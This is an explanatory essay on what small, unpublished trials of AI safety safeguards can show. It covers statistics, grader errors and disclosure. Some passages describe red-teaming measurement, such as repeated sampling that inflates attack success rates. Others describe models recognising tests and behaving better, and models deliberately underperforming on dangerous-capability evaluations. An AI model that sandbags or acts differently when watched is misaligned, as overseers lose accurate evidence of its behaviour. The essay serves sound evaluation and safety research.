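# What small unpublished trials of AI safety interventions can show

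## What counts as a small unpublished trial

A *safety intervention* is a change meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, and a trial tests whether it does. The change may be to the model, its training or its surroundings. For example, a developer might give the model extra training on which requests to refuse, or add a second model that screens the first one's answers before a user sees them. AI developers often try such changes on a small scale inside the company. Outsiders may then hear nothing about the result, or may hear of it through one line in a report or a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

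Developers' own tests still matter. Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main empirical basis for their decisions (red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures). How much weight a small trial deserves depends first on what someone tried, against what, and what they counted.

### The parts of a trial

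A trial has five parts: the intervention, the system that receives it, a *comparator* (the condition without the intervention), an outcome, and a unit to count. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a published trial of a safety prompt for language models in medicine, has all five. The intervention is a wrapper of instructions about whether the evidence is sufficient. The systems are several language models, and the comparator is the same models with a standard prompt. The main outcome is the difference in risk between the two conditions. The unit is a case that a model answers under both conditions, so each case serves as its own control. Two extra arms use matched prompts with neutral or formatting-only scaffolding, because added structure alone might improve a model's answers. The trial also tracks a side effect, each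 model's loss of diagnostic accuracy.

"Judge-dependent" in that title means that the measured gain in safety varied with the judge that scored the answers. Kaur makes the more general point that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure that elicits the harm, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and how the prompts are sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

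Whether a trial is small depends on the unit being counted. In safety work the unit may be a run (one pass of the model through a task), a scenario (one test situation, which may get many runs), a user, or a whole trained model. A trial with 10,000 runs can still be tiny if they cover few scenarios or models. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a pilot of a new set of test items with 54 rows of data, which come from 18 items and three models. The sample size is 54 for a claim about those particular answers, nearer 18 for a claim about situations of that kind, and three for a claim about language models in general. The paper presents the pilot as a calibration of the measuring method rather than as evidence that one model is safer than another, which seems right.

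### What a trial is not

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, with no intervention involved. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how, in 2024, Newton Cheng of the AI company Anthropic launched a thousand copies of an AI program with instructions to break into simulated computer systems. It would have been a trial if his team had made the same attempts with and without a new safeguard and counted the break-ins each time.

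A *demonstration* shows that something can happen. If a researcher finds a phrasing that gets past a filter, and it works again the next day, the researcher has shown that the filter can fail. Kaur observes that a reproduced failure bears on whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, while clean results provide little evidence about this when the harm is rare. But the researcher still doesn't know how often the filter fails. Similarly, a developer who shows a safeguard stopping one well-known attack doesn't know how often the safeguard fails.

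*Routine product testing* looks more like a trial, because it usually compares two versions of a model. A team reruns a fixed set of harmful requests before each release to check that the model still refuses them. The new version may differ from the old one in its training data, system prompt and much else, so the team can't attribute a better score to any single safety measure.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers another related kind of experiment, which randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system and compares how they do. These are proper trials, with a comparator and a causal question, but they test access to AI. They become trials of a safety intervention only if the groups differ in the safeguard.

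### What a pilot is for

In medicine, a *pilot trial* tests the methods of a larger study before anyone pays for that study. *Pilot Studies*, guidance from NCCIH, a research centre of the US National Institutes of Health, says that a pilot answers "Can I do this?" and leaves "Does this intervention work?" to the full trial. So investigators record how many patients enrol per month, how many drop out, and whether staff deliver the treatment as planned. They should also set a standard in advance, for example that at least 70 percent of participants in each group attend 8 of 12 sessions.

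Why not look at whether the patients got better, since the data are there anyway? Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011), in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research*, give two reasons. At the pilot stage the investigators know little about how to apply the treatment or run the study, so a poor result may reflect clumsy execution. And the sample is too small. Their example has 18 patients in each of two groups and an observed effect of *d* = 0.5, meaning that the group averages differ by half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval (a range computed so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value 95% of the time) is roughly

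$$d \pm \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.5 \pm \frac{4}{\sqrt{36}},$$

or −0.17 to 1.17. The treatment might be slightly harmful or enormously helpful. An investigator who used the two ends of that range to plan the next trial would arrive at anything from 576 patients per group down to 12. Even this understates the problem, since the range includes zero and no trial is large enough to detect an effect of zero.

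Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warned that researchers who rely on pilots in this way will most likely abandon studies worth doing and make the remaining ones too small. If the pilot's estimate is too low by chance, they drop a good treatment. If it is too high, they enroll too few patients in the next trial, which then lacks *power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Leon and colleagues say that a pilot shows almost nothing about safety unless there is a death or repeated serious harm. If none of 15 patients on a drug reports suicidal thoughts, the true rate could still be as high as 20 percent.

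Many researchers ignore this advice. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey by Arain, Campbell and colleagues (2010), *What is a pilot or feasibility study?*, which found that researchers had run significance tests in 21 of 26 published pilots. It also partly defends the practice. If the main purpose of a pilot is to provide preliminary evidence of benefit, investigators can relax the significance threshold, and some statisticians would accept a false-positive rate of 20 or 25 percent. *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, the protocol for a trial with 158 children, describes how the investigators will use their pilot's results. They will not go on to a definitive trial if the estimated benefit is zero or less and the pilot had no serious flaws. They will probably also stop if even the optimistic end of the estimate is too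 small to matter for public health. Otherwise they will go ahead and use the estimate to set the size of the next trial, which Kraemer and her colleagues warned against. The two sides disagree about how to use a pilot to plan the next study, but neither claims that the pilot proves the treatment works.

Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, define a pilot as a future study, or part of one, carried out on a smaller scale to learn whether and how to proceed. They found that researchers also use the word for any small, often opportunistic trial of whether a treatment works. *Where is the Power in a Power Analysis?* raises the suspicion that some authors add "pilot" to a title because it is quicker than collecting more data. A developer who tries a safeguard on 40 prompts, likes the result and ships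 it has run a small trial, but not a pilot by the 2016 definition, because the trial wasn't preparation for a later study.

The successor to a small trial is a *confirmatory trial*, in which the investigators fix the size, outcome measure and analysis in advance to test a stated claim. This definition follows the FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the US drug regulator's version of an international guideline, which treats confirmatory trials as the normal route to firm evidence. Exploratory trials, in which the data can suggest the hypothesis, add to the evidence but cannot supply formal proof.

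Some AI researchers already separate the stages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, began with an engineering pilot of about 130 cases per configuration. The researchers used it to check that their software worked, then threw the data away. Separate probes, with 50 cases per condition, helped them form hypotheses, which they registered before the next phase. They concede that these earlier probes make the later results less novel as predictions.

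A confirmatory trial doesn't have to be public, either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registers and review the methods of sensitive studies before data collection starts. A developer could then keep its plan private and still show that it had set the plan in advance.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Leon's first reason applies almost unchanged to AI. A team in its first week with a new monitoring system is still rewriting the monitor's instructions and adjusting its alarm threshold, so an early score may describe a version that nobody will deploy. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) applies the medical view to AI systems in the field, arguing that pilots are good for finding obstacles because the team can change course, but that this freedom usually makes the data unfit for rigorous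 conclusions about effectiveness.

The second reason, sample size, only partly carries over from medicine to AI. Medical pilots are small because patients arrive slowly and cost money, while model runs are relatively cheap. A team that has tried 15 scenarios can often try 1,500 within days. It can also run each scenario with and without the safeguard from the same starting point, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Long tasks and expert graders make runs more expensive, but a very small number of runs still needs an explanation, whereas a small number of patients does not.

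If the intervention is a change to training, each new observation at the level of trained models requires another training run, and a developer may have only one model with the change and one without. Running each model a thousand times will measure the difference between those two models quite precisely, but it can't separate the effect of the training method from random variation between training runs. Real users are also hard to get under controlled conditions, and they remember what happened last time. Researchers can't produce more real incidents on demand. The medical warnings therefore apply in full to trained models, real users and real incidents.

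An AI intervention can also change during its trial, a problem drug researchers mostly avoid because a pill stays the same throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that medicine's reporting checklists assume a static intervention, while AI developers update their models, rewrite prompts and release new variants faster than a conventional trial can finish.

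### Degrees of non-publication

In medicine too, the results of early-phase studies often go unreported, according to a passing remark in Friedman's *Why we should report results from clinical trial pilot studies* (2013). "Unpublished" covers several situations, and outsiders have much more information to work with in some than in others.

| Degree | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Unmentioned | Nothing, including any sign that the trial took place |
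| Mentioned without figures | A statement that the developer ran a test |
| Summarised | A headline result, with little about the design or the cases behind it |
| Published with redactions | A report from which the developer has cut some parts |
| Reviewed in confidence | The judgement of an outsider who saw material that the public cannot see |
| Fully published | Methods, materials and results in enough detail for others to check |

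The first degree is hard to study because outsiders cannot distinguish a trial that nobody mentions from one that nobody ran. The research firm SemiAnalysis came close when it examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, as reported in Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) (roughly, "A disclosure gap in AI safety testing in China"). It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results available by the launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general assurances, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek's public statement that it conducts safety evaluations and attack tests, which on its own is a mention without figures. The firm cautioned that a missing result does not prove that no test was run.

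Unpublished results sometimes become known through second-hand accounts. In October 2024 about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise under a US government programme, and the organisers completed a report that was never published. The public knows about it from people who spoke to reporters, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The exercise looked for weaknesses rather than testing a safeguard, but a small trial can become known in the same way, through a summary that nobody can check against the original.

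Confidential review is hard to place in this order because the reviewer may see far more than any reader of a redacted report, while the public sees less. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described voluntary government reviews of new models in the United States. The framework itself is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders therefore have only a mention without figures, however thorough the review was.

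### Four questions for any trial

A reader can assess any trial for four kinds of validity, however much of it has been disclosed. They come from a 2002 framework by the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts to AI. A trial has *statistical conclusion validity* if the numbers are sufficient to support the claimed effect. It has *internal validity* if the intervention caused the change, rather than some other difference between the conditions. It has *construct validity* if the outcome measure captures what people care about, such as harmful behaviour, rather than only a convenient stand-in. It has *external validity* if the result holds for other models, tasks and conditions.

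A good answer to one of the four questions cannot make up for a bad answer to another. Ten thousand runs do not help, for example, if the trial measured the wrong thing. Secrecy also makes some of the questions harder to answer than others. An outsider can begin to answer the first from a summary that gives two failure rates, the number of cases and the unit. The second requires the design of the trial, and the third requires the test items and the scoring rule. Answering the fourth usually requires running the trial again somewhere else.

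## How much a small number of observations can show

To see how much a small trial can establish, suppose a developer tests a new safeguard by making 40 runs with it and 40 without. Harmful behaviour occurs in 3 of the runs with the safeguard (7.5%) and 8 of the runs without it (20%). The developer could truthfully write in an internal summary that the rate of harmful behaviour fell by more than half.

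### Three failures against eight

The developer wants to know the rate over an unlimited number of similar runs, and 40 runs give only an estimate of it. The *Wilson interval* is one way to put a range around that estimate. It contains every true rate $p$ that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ unsurprising, which here means no more than 1.96 standard errors away (a standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth):

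$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 3 of 40 runs are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 20%. If 8 of 40 are harmful, it is about 10% to 35%. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the true rates differ, because for them to be equal, the first estimate would have to be too low and the second too high.

*Fisher's exact test* compares the two groups directly. It holds the total at 11 harmful runs out of 80 and calculates how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups of 40 would split the harmful ones at least as unevenly as 3 and 8, in either direction. This would happen about 19% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.19. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which would have required 11 harmful runs without the safeguard instead of 8.

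The trial gives some reason to think that the safeguard helps, but almost no idea by how much. A 95% interval for the reduction in the harm rate runs from about −3 to 28 percentage points, so the safeguard might increase harm slightly or prevent most of it. The p-value of 0.19 does not mean that there is a 19% chance the safeguard is useless, nor does it show that the safeguard has no effect.

If the developer used the same 40 tasks in both conditions, the results can also be compared task by task, but this takes more than the totals. If the three tasks that went wrong with the safeguard also went wrong without it, the safeguard fixed five tasks and broke none, and an exact test on those five gives a p-value of about 0.06. If those three tasks succeeded without the safeguard, it fixed eight and broke three, and the p-value is about 0.23. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical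 guide from Anthropic, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, because the difficulty of each question cancels out. By his formula, if the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference (the guide's worked example gives a third because of an arithmetic slip).

### Which interval to use for 40 runs

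Miller's basic interval is simpler than Wilson's. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. The evaluator estimates the standard error from the data, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. This works well with thousands of questions, but for 3 failures in 40 it gives a range from −0.7% to 15.7%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures in 40, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that the safeguard is certain never to fail.

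Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals and some alternatives by simulating evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counting how often each kind of interval contained the known true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% central-limit intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the trial's own data, also performed badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, either of which takes a line or two of code.

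Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller mainly about small evaluations. They accept that the central limit theorem is fine for large ones, and most of Miller's examples have thousands of questions. There is no good reason to use the central-limit interval for 40 runs, but Miller's advice on pairing and on planning the size of a trial is still useful for small trials.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the trial, and updates it with the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. With that prior, the invented trial gives a probability of about 94% that the safeguard lowers the harm rate, which sounds far more encouraging than the p-value of 0.19 from Fisher's two-sided test. The results differ partly because the two-sided test also counts splits that go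 against the safeguard, and partly because of the prior. Without those splits, the p-value is about 0.10. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Altham that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors, and with those priors the probability is 90%.

A developer who has seen many safeguards achieve little might start out even more sceptical. Suppose she is 95% sure before the trial that the safeguard changes the odds of harm by no more than a factor of two in either direction. After the same 11 failures, she would be only about three-quarters sure that it helps.

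The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues don't show which prior is right. In their main tests, they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees good results on average. When they tested cases where that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the central-limit ones. That is a reason to trust the Bayesian method more, but a developer who reports "94% likely to work" still needs to state the prior and show how much the figure changes under a different one.

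### Forty runs with no failures

Now suppose that none of the 40 runs with the safeguard produced harmful behaviour. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

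The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 40 runs the bound is about 7%. (This is a one-sided bound, since the rate can't be below zero.)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the 3/n rule when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster of their own. They recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. Leon and colleagues' figure of 20 percent for 15 patients without suicidal thoughts also matches the rule (3/15), while the exact formula gives 18 percent.

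A few dozen clean runs are weak evidence against rare, severe failures. If the safeguard lets an AI agent delete a customer's data once in every 1,000 runs, the developer would still see 40 clean runs 96% of the time. A perfect safeguard would produce them every time, so the clean result hardly helps to tell the two apart. Getting the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a product that handles a million such runs would have about 1,000 deletions. The upper bound also doesn't depend on how severe the failure is, so after 40 clean runs it is 7% for both rude replies and deleted data.

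A clean record also doesn't show that the safeguard made any difference. If the 40 runs without it were clean too, there was no harm for it to prevent. Comparing the upper bounds of two safeguards doesn't show their effect either, because a safeguard with 400 clean runs has a smaller upper bound than one with 40 just from being tested for longer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing interventions in this way, and adds that combining bounds compounds the pessimism built into each. For example, a developer might check each of 40 runs for ten kinds of harm and find none. The upper bound for each kind is 7.2%, and adding the ten bounds gives 72%, even though 40 runs without any harm put the upper bound on the overall rate of harm at 7.2%.

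The choice of prior matters a lot when there are no failures. For the 40 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 7.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 4.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting results like these. It argues that analysts should put what they actually know into the prior, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later calculation. That is reasonable advice for a developer making its own decision, but it is harder to accept in a safety claim addressed to outsiders, because the people who built the safeguard would supply both the prior and the data.

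### Runs that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat the 40 runs as independent, and they often aren't. A developer might write eight scenarios and run each five times. If a scenario happens to contain a temptation that the model can't resist, all five of its runs may fail together. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation* $r$, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With $m$ runs per scenario, the *design effect* is

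$$1 + (m-1)r$$

and dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With $m=5$ and $r=0.5$, the design effect is 3 and the 40 runs are worth about 13. The upper bound for a clean record rises from 7% to about 20%. If the trial had 3 and 8 failures, the two Wilson intervals widen to roughly 1–33% and 7–47%.

Running the same scenarios more often doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.5, eight scenarios never give more information than 16 independent runs, even if each scenario is run a thousand times. Extra runs keep adding precision only if the claim is about those eight scenarios alone. Miller also advises evaluators not to change a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, unless they want to study the model at the new setting. Lowering it makes repeated runs give more similar answers, so the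 result looks more stable, but it also changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for reworded versions of one scenario but much too high for scenarios that merely share a setting. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two sets of test questions for language models. It was about 0.74 for school maths problems that share a template, with different names and numbers filled in. In a set of programming tasks drawn from 12 software projects, it was only about 0.04 for tasks from the same project.

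In Qiu's maths test, a score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between repeated samples. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. Even the weak correlation in the programming test reduced the information in a sample when one project supplied many tasks. For example, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

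Evaluators can try to correct for this afterwards. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores in the same group. On one reading test, they were three times as large as the uncorrected ones. But the correction needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu put all 40 programming tasks in a single project and resampled by project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one group to resample. The correction also doesn't help in a trial with no failures. All the scores are identical, so the clustered standard error is zero and evaluators can't estimate the correlation from the data.

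Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar tasks. In the programming test, he used results from ten earlier systems to predict the typical loss of precision for other systems, and was accurate to within about 3% in most of the designs he tried. Developers usually have old evaluation results they can use this way, but outsiders usually don't. Outsiders who know the number of scenarios and runs can still check how a claim would change if the correlation were 0.1 or 0.7.

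### One trained model is a sample of one

If the safeguard is a filter added to an existing model, the trial can run the same model with and without it, so that only the filter differs. If the safeguard is extra training, the comparison also picks up random variation between training runs, such as differences in the order of the data. A number called the *seed* determines these random choices.

Suppose harm rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (This figure is also invented, though Qiu mentions work by Madaan and colleagues in 2024 that measured variation between seeds.) The difference between one model with the extra training and one without then has a standard deviation of about 7 points from seeds alone, however many runs each model gets. In the trial with 3 and 8 failures, chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points.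 Together, these give a 95% range of about 20 points either side of the observed 12.5-point reduction.

The remedy is to train more models. Five in each group would reduce the 7 points to about 3. If the trial has only one model in each group, the developer can't use it to estimate the variation between seeds, because that takes at least two models trained in the same way.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can test that model and ignore the others it might have trained. But if the developer claims that the training method makes models safer, the model is only one test of that method.

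### Weak trials and lucky results

Suppose the safeguard really does cut the harm rate from 20% to 10%. How many runs does a developer need for a good chance of detecting it? For a power of 80% and the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.09)}{0.01} \approx 200$$

independent runs in each group. A stricter threshold, such as the 0.005 that some researchers have proposed for AI trials, raises this to about 330. With 40 runs in each group, the power under Fisher's test is only about 15%. The developer would miss a safeguard that halves the harm rate in roughly five trials out of six.

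Detecting small differences takes far more data. In one of Miller's examples, where the paired differences have a variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Repeated runs help in some cases. In his example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

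A statistically significant result from a weak trial is likely to exaggerate the effect. With 40 runs in each group, the smallest difference that can reach significance under Fisher's test is 15 percentage points (six failures against none). If the true reduction is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least half, and the average such result is a reduction of about 22 points. Choosing the best of several such trials inflates the figure further.

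*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows how much statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect at different levels of power. At 80% power, they overstate it by 12% on average. The exaggeration becomes a serious problem below about 50% power, and below about 10% a significant result also has a substantial chance of being in the wrong direction. The paper's main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Even a sample of that size is small for this question, because known influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from that study would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

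This calculation requires a plausible true effect from outside the trial. Gelman and Carlin warn against using the trial's own estimate, because if that estimate is exaggerated, the calculation won't reveal it. For a new kind of AI safeguard, there may be little outside evidence. Gelman has since called these calculations mainly rhetorical. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on the methodologist Daniël Lakens's blog, expresses surprise at this, because the 2014 article recommends them much more forcefully. The arithmetic for the 40-run trial holds either way, but it depends on the assumed 10-point reduction.

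Button, Ioannidis and colleagues stress in *Power failure* (2013) that low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose a developer tests 100 safeguards, of which 20 work, and 5% of the useless ones pass by luck. At 80% power, 16 working safeguards and 4 useless ones reach significance, so four out of five positive results are correct. At 15% power, only 3 working safeguards reach significance, along with the same 4 useless ones, so most of the positive results are false.

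Button and her colleagues found very low average power in neuroscience. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies. The median power was 21%, but they objected that no single figure could describe the studies because power varied so much between subfields. Power also varies between small AI trials. A trial that looks for a fall from 60% to 10% needs very few runs, and nobody should dismiss it because another trial of the same size lacked the power to find a smaller effect.

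### A trial with 153 people

Trials with human participants reach these limits sooner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work involved in producing a virus. The trial measured capability uplift, or how much more people can do with AI than without it. It did not test a safeguard, and the models ran without their safety classifiers.

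The researchers registered the trial's design in advance and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%).

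The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, and the width of the interval depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people in each group. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than either set of figures implied, which left the trial with about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A safeguard trial can easily lose power in the same way if harmful behaviour is rarer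 than the developer expected.

Because the main outcome was so uninformative, the researchers then fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks in the study. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling also changed the estimate for the three-task outcome from 0.79 to 1.32, reversing the direction of the effect. Other results also suggest some benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

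Pooling is a sensible way to get more out of scarce data, but the estimate assumes that success at one task helps predict success at the others, and the researchers chose the statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They conclude that mid-2025 AI models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work and probably gave a modest benefit. The claim of a modest benefit fits the evidence better than the claim of no substantial increase, because both intervals include a doubling of the success rate.

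## Whether the trial measured the right thing

Suppose the developer repeats the invented trial with 4,000 runs in each condition instead of 40, and harmful behaviour again falls from 20% to 7.5%. Chance can no longer explain the difference, but the safeguard may still be useless. The developer may have counted a poor stand-in for harm. The grader may have made mistakes, or the two conditions may have differed in something besides the safeguard. The model may have behaved better only because it recognised that it was being tested.

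### Rates that mean different things

Developers often judge a safety measure by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. If two rates cover different kinds of request or count success differently, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

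Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. The rival method got one answer to each request. The new method got 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time, so the number of tries alone could produce a large gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, without any attack method. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study reportedly succeeded on 88%, although that study used a different judge.

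The same mistake can make a useless safeguard look good. If each try has a 5% chance of producing harm, ten tries will produce harm at least once in 40% of tasks. A developer who allows ten tries without the safeguard and one try with it will see the share of tasks with harm fall from 40% to 5%.

The 160 requests were labelled "harmful", but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were fine. With a test set like this, a safeguard can improve its score by making the model refuse harmless questions.

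### Mistakes by the grader

A judge, often another language model, usually decides whether each answer is harmful. If the true rate of harm is $\alpha$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates of harm are then 46% and 60%, although the true rates are equal. A judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to tell whether a comparison is fair.

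A safeguard can easily change how often the judge is wrong, because it changes what the answers look like. Suppose the true rate of harm is 20% with and without the safeguard, and the judge flags 5% of harmless answers as harmful in both conditions. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers without the safeguard but only 50% with it, because the safeguard makes the model open each answer with a warning, which the judge often mistakes for a refusal. The measured rate of harm falls from 22% to 14%, although the true rate hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case of the opposite error, in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

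A judge with the same error rates in both conditions can still hide a real benefit when harm is rare. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a reduction in harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% appears as a drop in flagged answers from 5.9% to 5.1%, because almost all the flagged answers are false alarms.

Developers can check a judge by reading some of the transcripts themselves. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a blog post about Anthropic's safety report on that model, quotes an example. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was refusing or deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed those with suspicious scores. Reading only the suspicious transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses, so a developer also needs to read a random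 sample of the transcripts the judge passed.

Outsiders usually can't make any of these checks. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) consider a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. To evaluate it, a reader would need the prompts, the judge's protocol, the scoring rules and the exact model version. According to the paper, developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters.

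### Conditions that differ in more than the safeguard

Comparing results across trials can mislead when the trials ran under different conditions. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes an example, though it tested AI assistance rather than a safeguard. Experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average. In earlier trials, experts had four days with Opus 4.5 and scored 0.61, and two days with Opus 4 and scored 0.50. The average score rose with each extra day and the number of critical errors fell, so the lower score with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 may not mean that the newer model helped less. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the differences. The control group in the Opus 4.6 trial also had three days, so comparing it with the group that used the model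 is fair in this respect.

An internal safeguard trial can go wrong in the same way if the team compares this month's results with figures from an earlier test. Someone may have changed the system prompt, the time limit or the judge between the two tests.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can produce a hidden difference of this kind. If the model recognises the test equally often in both conditions and behaves well whenever it does, both measured rates of bad behaviour are too low, and the developer may miss a real benefit. If the safeguard makes the model more likely to recognise a test, the developer may see a benefit that disappears in ordinary use.

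### Training models not to scheme

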